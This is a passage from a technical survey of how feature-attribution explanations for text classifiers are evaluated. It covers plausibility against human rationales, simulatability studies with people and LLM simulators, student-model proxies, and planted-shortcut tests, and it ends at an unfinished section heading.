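A token F1 of 1 is also not a realistic target. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority vote, the average token F1 was about 0.80 for film reviews and e-SNLI. This figure overstates agreement, because each annotator's own marks counted towards the majority.

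### Results from HateXplain and DuTrust

Mathew and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the human rationales and used the five highest-scoring words as the highlight. The table shows their results with attention weights as the scores.

| Model | Accuracy | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| Recurrent network, with rationales | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
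| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, with rationales | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |

The most accurate classifier had the lowest AUPRC and IoU F1. Training on rationales made the recurrent network's explanations much more plausible but BERT's less so. Mathew and colleagues had tuned the models for classification, and they suggest that a slightly less accurate model with better explanations might be preferable for some tasks. The measures also rank the models differently. When both are trained on labels only, BERT scores far higher than the recurrent network on token F1 but lower on IoU F1.

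All of these scores treat each annotator's marks, or the average of them, as one reason for the label. But a text can contain several reasons, each sufficient on its own. *DUTRUST* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a Chinese sentiment dataset from the technology company Baidu, allows for this. It contains 1,502 texts that users had submitted to a sentiment analysis service, along with an altered version of each. Annotators listed every set of words that would support the label on its own. For example, a complaint about a hair salon, translated as "Service attitude is bad, and the perm is unacceptable", has two such sets, "attitude is bad" and "perm is unacceptable". The average text has 1.4 sets.

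Other annotators then scored each set on whether it was enough to support the label, whether it made sense, and whether it contained unnecessary words. Sets with low scores went back for correction until they passed.

To score an explanation, Wang and colleagues compare it with each set and use the best match. An explanation that highlights only "attitude is bad" gets a token F1 of 1. If all six words formed a single rationale, the same explanation would have a recall of one half and a token F1 of 0.67. A drawback of this rule is that an explanation covering both complaints also gets 0.67, because its precision is one half against either set, even though it includes more of the evidence.

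Across four models, the average F1 was 37 to 40 percent for LIME, 35 to 39 percent for integrated gradients and 25 to 33 percent for attention. But on the film reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, attention had matched the words people marked better than LIME did, so neither method is more plausible in general.

Wang and colleagues also found that LIME's explanations matched the words people marked slightly better when the model was more accurate. Among the three pretrained models, the F1 rose from 37.8 to 39.8 percent as accuracy rose from 65 to 68 percent. This fits a warning in the systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy and not the explanation's faithfulness. A model that has learned a task well will often rely on the same words as people, so its explanations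 can become more plausible without any improvement in the attribution method.

### When annotators disagree

People can agree on a label but disagree on the reason for it. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives an example where every annotator thought one sentence followed from another, but agreement on the highlighted words was only 0.08. This is Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In another example, the annotators split 30, 40 and 30 percent over three labels, yet agreement on the words was 0.43. Part of the disagreement comes from the software, since making annotators click each word separately raised agreement.

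A majority vote hides these differences. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (May 2026), Benedetta Muscato and colleagues examined how this affects plausibility scores. They used the English dataset HateXplain and a Portuguese dataset in which two experts annotated 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Krippendorff's alpha for the rationales was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese. For the labels it was 0.42 and 0.75, so the English annotators agreed slightly more on the words than on whether a post was hateful.

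Muscato and colleagues compared several ways of combining the annotators' marks. A "hard" rationale keeps the words that the majority marked. A "soft" rationale scores each word by how many annotators marked it. They also tried the union of all marked words and a random sample of words. They trained BERT models to match their attention to one of these versions, then compared the attention weights with the human rationales. The table shows the results for the training method that gave the more plausible explanations.

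| Rationales used in training | English: IoU F1 / token F1 / AUPRC | Portuguese: IoU F1 / token F1 / AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (majority vote) | 0.54 / 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.75 / 0.83 |
| Union of all marks | 0.48 / 0.61 / 0.76 | 0.32 / 0.56 / 0.76 |
| Random words | 0.56 / 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.69 |
| Soft, better version | 0.53 / 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.43 / 0.66 / 0.81 |
| Soft, other version | 0.37 / 0.47 / 0.73 | 0.11 / 0.32 / 0.66 |

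Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer rationales generally do better, but these figures only partly support that. In English, the better soft version scores highest on token F1 and AUPRC. In Portuguese, where the annotators agreed more, the majority vote scores highest on all three measures. The two soft versions differ only in the loss function, the formula that training minimises, yet the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between hard and soft. Each result comes from a single training run. Most worryingly, the model trained on random words has the highest IoU F1 in English.

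The best model often depended on the plausibility measure. Across about ten models per dataset, the correlation between IoU F1 and token F1 was 0.78 in English and 0.90 in Portuguese. The correlations were 0.50 and 0.65 for token F1 and AUPRC, and 0.01 and 0.35 for IoU F1 and AUPRC. These numbers are imprecise because, with so few models, one can confidently distinguish a correlation from zero only if it is above roughly 0.65. But they do show that one cannot assume a model with a good IoU F1 also has a good AUPRC.

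The two measures ranked two English models from the other training method in opposite order. The model that learned from majority votes had an IoU F1 of 0.14 and an AUPRC of 0.75, while the model that learned from the union of all marks had 0.50 and 0.24. The first model ranked the words well, but the highlights taken from its ranking rarely overlapped enough with the human highlights to pass the threshold. A paper that reported only one measure could present either model as clearly more plausible, depending on the measure.

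### The objection that overlap rewards looking human

The main objection is that human rationales contain no information about the model. A program that highlighted every word in a dictionary of insults, without access to any attack filter, would match the human rationales for many attacking comments. It would get a good token F1 as an explanation of any filter, including one that relied on the length of the comment.

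A faithful explanation can also score badly, as when a model relies on "horror" in a film review but people did not mark that word. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns that overlap measures are unfair whenever a model's reasons differ from human ones. For this reason, *BAGEL* rejects the older practice of calling overlap with human rationales the "accuracy" of an explanation.

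Jacovi and Goldberg go further and object to plausibility as a goal. People who explain their own actions often want to justify them or to persuade someone. A user of an AI system wants to understand how the system reached a decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. If developers reward explanations for being convincing, the system's objective conflicts with what the user wants. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

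Resck and colleagues reply that one can pursue plausibility by changing the model without changing the explanation method. They add a second objective to ordinary training, which is for the model to give the correct class a high score when given only the human rationale and a low score when given random words from the same text. They vary the weight of this objective to produce a range of models, then choose one with a good balance between the two objectives.

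The gains were mostly modest. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the AUPRC of LIME's explanations on HateXplain rose by 1.1 percentage points and the model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points. A simpler model based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of AUPRC but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. On film reviews, no model gained a full point.

Whether this answers the objection depends on the attribution method. If LIME is faithful, a more human-like highlight means the model now relies more on the words people would choose, which is a real improvement. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning assumes a faithful method. They checked this with removal tests on the DistilBERT model, where sufficiency rose by 0.25 and comprehensiveness fell by 0.03. But a model trained on short fragments should do better on them anyway, so the higher sufficiency is weak evidence that LIME describes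 the model correctly.

A more modest reply is that plausibility is a separate requirement and was never meant to measure faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists plausibility separately. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up part of the original case. Overlap with human rationales can show that a highlight would make sense to a reader, but it can reveal that a model is right for the wrong reasons only if other evidence shows that the attribution is faithful.

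### Marking words and rating highlights

Some studies ask people to rate the model's highlights, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of marking words themselves. The two tasks are not equivalent, because people tend to make different errors in each. Resck and colleagues decided against a rating study because they considered it equivalent to the annotation that already existed.

Annotators mark words without seeing the model's highlight, so it cannot influence them. But their marks depend on the instructions and on how much effort they make, and they usually have to justify a label that someone else chose. They can also overlook good evidence. An explanation that highlights this evidence then gets a lower score, and nobody has a chance to notice the error.

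Raters can give credit for evidence they would not have thought of, but they risk confirmation bias. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* raises this concern about people who interpret highlighted parts of an input as the explanation of a prediction. Both legal experts and crowd workers can often find some connection between a prediction and a highlight once they have seen them together.

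Muscato and colleagues also ran a small rating study, in which five people judged a model's highlights for 40 English posts. Agreement was low. For a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two raters gave the highlight a 4 for plausibility, and the other three gave it 3, 2 and 1.

The raters agreed much more on a hostile post about Muslims, where four of the five gave the highlight a 4. The 11 highlighted words included "if", "do", "my" and "who", which few people would mark as reasons for calling a post hateful. If an annotator marked none of those four, the highlight's precision would be at most 7/11, or 0.64.

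The raters also scored faithfulness, partly by judging whether the prediction would probably change without the highlighted words. Four of the five gave the same highlight a 5. They could only guess, but running the model once on the post without those words would have shown whether the prediction changed.

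## Third view: measure whether the explanation helps someone

The third view holds that people want explanations so that they can do something, such as correct a wrong decision or repair a model, and that an explanation that doesn't help anyone do anything has no value. Ratings don't measure this help, because they record only what people think of an explanation. Suppose a moderator has worked with an attack filter's highlights for a month. The highlights have high comprehensiveness and overlap well with human rationales, and the moderator likes them. If the moderator is still no better at spotting the filter's mistakes than a colleague who has never seen a highlight, then on this view the highlights have failed.

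Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also argue against relying on removal tests alone. In a removal test, researchers decide in advance how to change the input and which response counts as correct. For example, masking the words ranked most important should lower the probability of the model's prediction. Someone who understands a model should also be able to predict how it responds to many other changes.

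Most experiments in this tradition therefore measure simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions of the task in 2017. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a text. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of the text. Either way, the explanation gets credit only for the improvement:

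gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people correctly predict 60 of a filter's 100 decisions without highlights and 72 with them, the gain is 12 percentage points. The score without highlights matters because people can predict much of what an accurate classifier does by judging the texts themselves.

### Guessing the output from a highlighted text

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowd workers film reviews and newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity, with 10 or 20 words highlighted. The workers had to guess what a neural network had predicted, even if they thought the prediction was wrong. Five workers judged each highlighted text, giving over 15,000 guesses in total. Nguyen also calculated AOPC, the averaged removal score, for the top ten words.

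| Method that chose the words | Film reviews: AOPC / correct guesses | Newsgroup posts: AOPC / correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.01 / 52% | 0.01 / 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered texts | 0.21 / 80% | 0.13 / 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered texts | 0.24 / 85% | 0.14 / 76% |
| Deleting each word in turn | 0.24 / 87% | 0.14 / 74% |
| Gradients | 0.24 / 85% | 0.14 / 79% |

Random highlights are much worse than the rest by both the deletion scores and the workers' guesses. Both measures also show that LIME needs more than 500 altered texts on film reviews. In another experiment, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. The more words Nguyen replaced, the less often workers guessed correctly, so the task is sensitive to the quality of the highlight.

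The two measures were much less closely related for individual texts. On film reviews, the correlation between a highlight's AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the class and on whether the network was right. For correctly classified posts from one of the two newsgroups it was −0.16, so highlights with better deletion scores tended to go with slightly worse guesses. Most of these correlations are weak, although Nguyen calls them moderate. Even a regression that combined AOPC with the network's confidence and the type of outcome explained only 13 percent of the variation in the workers' accuracy on film reviews.

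In one example, the network confidently assigned a post from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". Deleting only a few words changed the prediction, so the explanation did well on the deletion test. The highlighted words were more common in the Christianity group, but few people would guess that about "thank" or "mail", and the workers wrongly answered that the network had predicted atheism. The explanation was probably faithful, but useless to readers who didn't know the training data. Nguyen suggests also showing the words that counted against the prediction, such as "atheists", or how often each word occurs in each class.

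The classifier's errors were the most informative cases, because when a classifier is right, workers can guess its answer by reading the text and ignoring the highlights. For correctly classified posts from one newsgroup, workers were right 66 percent of the time with ten random words highlighted and 65 percent with the words chosen by deletion. For positive film reviews that the network had mistaken for negative ones, they were right 36 percent of the time with random words and 78 percent with words chosen by deletion. A study that samples texts in their natural proportions could easily miss this benefit, because most of its texts would be correctly classified.

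### Predicting the model on new cases

In Nguyen's task, workers who see "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted in a review can infer that the network classified it as positive, but they may not learn anything that would help them with the next review. LIME explanations normally include the predicted probability, which reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to prevent this.

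In their forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, and then predicted the model's output for up to 32 new texts. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new texts again. The new texts never came with an explanation, so any improvement had to come from what participants had learned about the model. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for altered texts twice, and saw explanations of the original predictions only the second time.

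Hase and Bansal also chose the texts so that the model was wrong on half of them and so that half of the alterations changed its prediction. Someone who gave the true label every time would score 50 percent in the forward test.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which finds a few words that nearly guarantee the prediction; a prototype, which is a similar example from the training data; a series of edits that ends when the prediction flips; and a combination of all four. Some participants worked with short film reviews, others with tables of personal data from which a model predicted income. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence margins.

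| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Edits that flip the prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Without explanations, participants were right about 63 percent of the time on film reviews and 71 percent on income data. Only LIME on income data produced a clear improvement. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. These are two significant results out of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

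The margins are wide, however, so the experiment shows only that any benefit to these participants was probably not much more than ten points. It doesn't show that LIME is useless for text. The result is still sobering, because people had used LIME for four years on the assumption that it helps.

One of the failures shows a limit of all attributions. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it as negative. LIME's explanation had a baseline of 0.91 and gave five words weights below 0.04, so its linear model predicted a positive review almost regardless of the words. Nothing in the explanation suggested that the prediction would flip. Even with accurate weights, an attribution only covers the words in the text, so it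 can't tell the reader how adding "devoid" would change the prediction.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8, although it had hardly improved their predictions. On the counterfactual test with film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings may therefore be unrelated to whether an explanation helps, which is a good reason not to replace a performance test with a rating study.

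### Help with what?

Predicting the model is only one thing that people do with explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared nine methods on three tasks that correspond to different uses:

- Participants saw what two classifiers had highlighted in the same text and chose the more reasonable classifier. One was in fact clearly more accurate than the other.
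- Participants saw only the top three words or phrases behind a confident prediction and guessed the class. The right answer was whatever the classifier had predicted.
- Participants saw an uncertain prediction with its probabilities, the top three pieces of evidence for it and the top three against it. They guessed the true class without seeing the text.

Crowd workers did the tasks for Amazon product reviews, and graduates and postgraduate students did them for abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. The classifiers got half of the texts in each task wrong. A confident answer scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and a less confident answer scored 0.5 or −0.5, so random guessing between two classes averages zero. The table shows four of the methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and Grad-CAM-Text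 uses gradients to find the phrases that mattered most.

| Method | Choose the better classifier: reviews / abstracts | Guess the prediction: reviews / abstracts | Find the true class: reviews / abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

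Of the nine methods, LIME was the best at helping people guess the classifier's prediction, but it was no better than random words at helping them find the true class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME finds convincing words both for and against a prediction, which leaves people undecided. LRP's evidence for a wrong prediction was often unconvincing, which could help people find the true class. In one case the classifier gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science 0.07, but LRP's evidence for physics included the phrase "derive policy gradients". The participant recognised the phrase as computer science and confidently chose the correct class.

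Such corrections were the exception, because with LRP's phrases, participants usually went along with the classifier's mistakes. They averaged 0.60 on texts it had classified correctly, but −0.43 on the product reviews and −0.26 on the abstracts it had misclassified.

In the second task, an explanation scores well if it leads people to the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. LIME scored 0.64 on misclassified texts because its words led people to the same wrong class as the classifier. This helps a developer who wants to know what the classifier will do, but it could harm a moderator who wants to know whether the comment is an attack. Anyone who claims that an explanation is useful therefore has to say for which task, and a result on one task is weak evidence about another.

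None of the methods helped participants much with the first task, although finding a bad model is one of the main reasons for using attributions. On product reviews, no method was significantly better than random words. Participants' choices also depended on factors unrelated to the model. When two explanations were about equally sensible, participants preferred the one with more highlighted text, and some penalised phrases that ran across the end of a sentence.

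### How readers misread highlights

An explanation can also fail because people misread it. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read the colours of a heat map as intended. The researchers showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word coloured at random, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model, which gave 7,500 ratings.

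Because the colours were random, a word's length and meaning had no connection with its score, whereas a real attribution method might give longer or more emotional words higher scores. Any effect of length or meaning on the ratings, after allowing for the colour, was therefore a misreading. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates these effects and allows for differences between participants.

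People's ratings depended on the colours, but also on the word's length, position, frequency, capitalisation, grammatical role and sentiment. Short words got lower ratings than long words with the same colour. Ratings were higher in short sentences and for words with strong sentiment, and they drifted during the experiment. Word length also had an effect in two further studies, one on fact-checking in German and one with real scores from integrated gradients.

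Part of the cause is visual, since a long word has a larger coloured area. People also expect the model to reason as they do, so a reader may see a strongly coloured comma and still conclude that it can't have mattered much. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses attributions to find faults, because the most revealing highlights are the ones that make no sense to a person, such as "Posting" in the classifier for posts about religion.

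Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. The first uses their statistical model to estimate how much people will over- or underrate each word, and adjusts the colour's strength to compensate. This reduced the drift over time. The second replaces the colours with a bar chart, which removed the effect of word length. Neither correction removed all the distortions. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) identified another source of distortion, the words next to the one a reader is judging.

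These findings make experiments with users harder to interpret. Such an experiment tests the attribution, the display and the reader together. If LIME didn't help Hase and Bansal's participants with film reviews, the scores may have been wrong, or the participants may have misread correct ones. A removal test avoids this ambiguity because it uses the scores directly.

### Student models as stand-ins

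Experiments with people are also slow and expensive, and most are too small to compare many methods. One alternative is to replace the person with a student model that learns to imitate the original model, called the teacher. If the student imitates the teacher better when it has the teacher's attributions, the attributions must contain usable information. Danish Pruthi and others tested text classifiers this way in 2022, using the teacher's word scores to guide the student's training.

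Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to translation in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. Each attribution is a map that scores every pair of a source word and a translated word. For each of three language pairs, they trained students from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs and combined the teacher's map with the student's own attention scores, for instance by multiplying the two. They measured the results in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

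In German-to-English translation, a student without a map scored 25.8. Multiplying in maps from one teacher raised the score to 45.8 with the teacher's attention weights, 35.4 with integrated gradients and 29.1 with a gradient-based version of Shapley values. A random map lowered it to 23.0, so the improvement depends on what is in the map.

But a user could not expect these gains. Calculating the map requires the finished translation, and the student receives the map during the test as well as in training, so it gets hints about the sentence it has to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an "oracle" setting and use the scores only to compare methods. They also ran a version in which the student had to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of a human one, which is closer to simulatability. In this version, the best German map raised the score from 54.6 to 75.4, but the map still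 leaked information about the target sentence.

Even when used only to compare methods, the test may favour some of them for the wrong reason. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another network to reproduce each kind of map. The better this network identified the three highest-scoring source words for each translated word, the more that kind of map helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. Attention maps may have done well because a student built around attention can use them easily, rather than because they describe the teacher accurately. The ranking also depended on the teacher. With maps from a larger teacher, attention scored 39.0, while a method that blanks out one word at a time inside the attention layers scored 51.4. With the three other ways of combining the scores, the German student did slightly worse with the larger teacher's attention maps than with no map.

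### Language models as simulators

A large language model can take the person's place more directly by reading the explanation and predicting what the model being explained will do. An LLM used this way is a simulator, as opposed to an LLM judge, which rates the explanation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) uses this approach to compare attributions with explanations that models write themselves. Hong and Roth gave three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a Wikipedia passage and a question about it. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. It did this once with only the first question and answer, and once with an explanation of that answer as well. Hong and Roth repeated this for 1,204 pairs of questions.

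The attributions are made readable by putting the highest-scoring part of the passage into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers the simulator predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
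| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words, the usual unit of attribution, did not help. Sentences were much better, and the models' step-by-step reasoning was better still. When a language model rewrote the evidence in more fluent prose, most of the benefit disappeared. The second row is puzzling because it contains everything in the first row plus one more word, but the gain is about five points smaller on average. The simulator is evidently affected by how an explanation is presented as well as by the information in it.

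The large gains from step-by-step reasoning are also less impressive than they look. In the successful example Hong and Roth give, the reasoning says that the passage does not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question asks when that office was founded, so the simulator could take the answer straight from the explanation. Hong and Roth also gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers.

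As a check, they trained student models on the same explanations. The two tests agreed most closely for step-by-step reasoning. For the attributions put into fixed sentences, the correlations were weak or negative, so a type of attribution that helped the simulator didn't necessarily help a student. Each correlation was computed from only a few values, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat either stand-in as a general measure of usefulness.

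### When the simulator solves the task itself

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether LLM simulators use explanations at all. It replicated and extended ConSim, a test Poché and others published a year earlier. The simulator sees 20 texts and a classifier's predictions for them, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. Poché and colleagues selected the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. They tested four open models as simulators on six datasets covering film reviews, news, emotions and the occupations of people in short biographies.

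Poché and colleagues compared attributions with written rationales and with concepts, which are lists of typical words for patterns inside the classifier. For three of the four simulators, average accuracy was between 64 and 68 percent with or without explanations. Concepts usually added one to three points, while attributions produced a significant gain for only one simulator, Qwen. With Llama, the fourth simulator, most explanations made the predictions significantly worse. Of the ten attribution methods tested, LIME came first with Qwen by less than half a percentage point, and none of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was significant.

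One reason could be that the explanations contained little useful information. But Poché and colleagues also found signs that simulators predict the correct label instead of the classifier's output. When a simulator was given only the task description and class names, it still scored above 70 percent on several datasets. Because the classifier was wrong half the time, always giving the correct label would score 50 percent. To reach 70, the simulator had to match at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) with no information about the classifier. Presumably the simulator and the classifier make the same mistakes on ambiguous texts.

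On one set of film reviews, the simulators were clearly judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels. Given only the task description, every simulator agreed with the correct labels more than 90 percent of the time and with the classifier about half the time. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered the scores.

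The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against it. Both methods scored 71.2 percent. Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as distinguishing similar emotions like anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators' own knowledge of the task largely determines their predictions, though they don't claim that the simulators ignore explanations completely.

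ConSim addresses this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator can no longer answer "surgeon" from general knowledge, and has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately worthless explanation that only names the predicted class, so a text classified as "surgeon" gets the explanation "surgeon".

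With the real class names visible, this explanation was no better than none, as it should be. With the names hidden, it scored 2 points above the best genuine concept method and almost 14 points above no explanation. The simulator learned from it that "Class_0" meant "surgeon" and could then solve the task itself. Hiding the names in the explanations too would not be enough, because related words also reveal them. A highlight on "dentistry" would presumably reveal the class in the same way, so an attribution method could score well in this test just by marking words that are typical of the class.

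Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the classifier's errors, since these are what distinguish it from a good solution to the task.
- Add a control explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of the effects as well as their significance.
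- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

All of their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Much stronger models are now available, and they may be better at following an explanation that contradicts the answer they would otherwise give. But they are also better at the underlying tasks, which could make them more likely to solve the task directly and ignore the explanation, so the control explanation would still be necessary.

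## Fourth view: use test cases where the right answer is known

None of the tests so far compares an explanation with an answer known to be correct. A removal test measures how a model's output changes when words are removed, but nobody knows how large the change would be if the explanation had picked exactly the right words. Human rationales mark the words that people find important, which may not be the words the model used. A user who predicts the model's output badly may have misread a correct heat map. The fourth view is that researchers should first test an attribution method on cases where they already know which words matter to the model.

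*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows why developers need test cases with known answers. Four common methods scored the words of one film review for the same BERT classifier. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with good reviews could take the scores as evidence for or against the suspicion, depending on the method.

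### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but would fail elsewhere, such as treating "Posting" as a sign of atheism. Bastings and colleagues teach a classifier a shortcut they designed. In the simplest version, they copy some texts from a dataset, insert one of two invented tokens, "#0" or "#1", at a random place in each, and set the label to match the token, so even a harmless comment with "#1" in it is labeled toxic. They add these texts to the original data, making it 20 percent larger, and train the classifier on the mixture.

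Next they check that the classifier uses the shortcut. On new texts that all contain a planted token, it should almost always be right, and its accuracy was at least 99.7 percent. A classifier trained on the original data should do no better than chance on these texts, and its accuracy was 50 percent. They run the attribution methods only after this check. Nothing else in these texts predicts the label, so the planted token should get the highest score.

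In a harder version, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third invented token is also present. In another, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. In both versions, Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier would be less likely to treat texts with a shortcut as a separate kind of input. The main measure is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. They compute it on the top-ranked token in the single-token version and on the top two in the others.

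How one reduces a word's gradient to a single score turned out to be crucial. The gradient consists of hundreds of numbers, one for each number in the word's embedding. One can take its overall size, which ignores signs, or its average, in which positive and negative numbers cancel out. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a size of 4.2 but an average of 0.

The table shows precision for Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. Each cell gives results for the single token, the token that needs another token, and the ordered pair.

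| Method | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

The size of the gradient is nearly perfect for BERT, with precision of at least 0.87 on two sets of film reviews. For the recurrent network, it is one of the worst methods tested. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that let information bypass them. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gaps are large.

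Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On short film reviews with a planted ordered pair of tokens, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.71 for BERT with a baseline of mask tokens and 0.14 with a baseline of padding. In a study by Pezeshkpour and others from about the same time, a gradient method found single planted tokens only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the study's use of averaged gradients, so it probably does not mean that gradients fail in general.

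Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, go further and make the natural words useless for predicting the label throughout the dataset. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted cue then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). When r = 0.5, this limit is 50 percent, so a classifier with 97 percent accuracy must be using the cue.

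In their main experiment on text, they gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Recurrent networks with attention learned this rule with over 97 percent accuracy, so nearly all their attention should have gone to articles, which made up 7.9 percent of the words. Over 11 training runs, articles received an average of 10.3 percent of the attention.

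Zhou and colleagues then made the articles in one half of each review match the label and used the articles in the other half as decoys. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent of the attention and the decoys received 12.6 percent. The weights may still accurately reflect the network's computation, because a recurrent network mixes information about neighbouring words and can detect an article by attending to the word next to it. But a user who reads the weights as scores for words would be misled.

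Models with a built-in highlight did much better on the simple version, where most of them picked out the articles almost perfectly. With decoys, they still highlighted almost only articles, but some of these were decoys, especially in the model trained by reinforcement learning. The design guarantees that the final classifier receives only the highlighted words, but the classifier doesn't have to use all of them.

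### TextFocus: joining sentences from different classes

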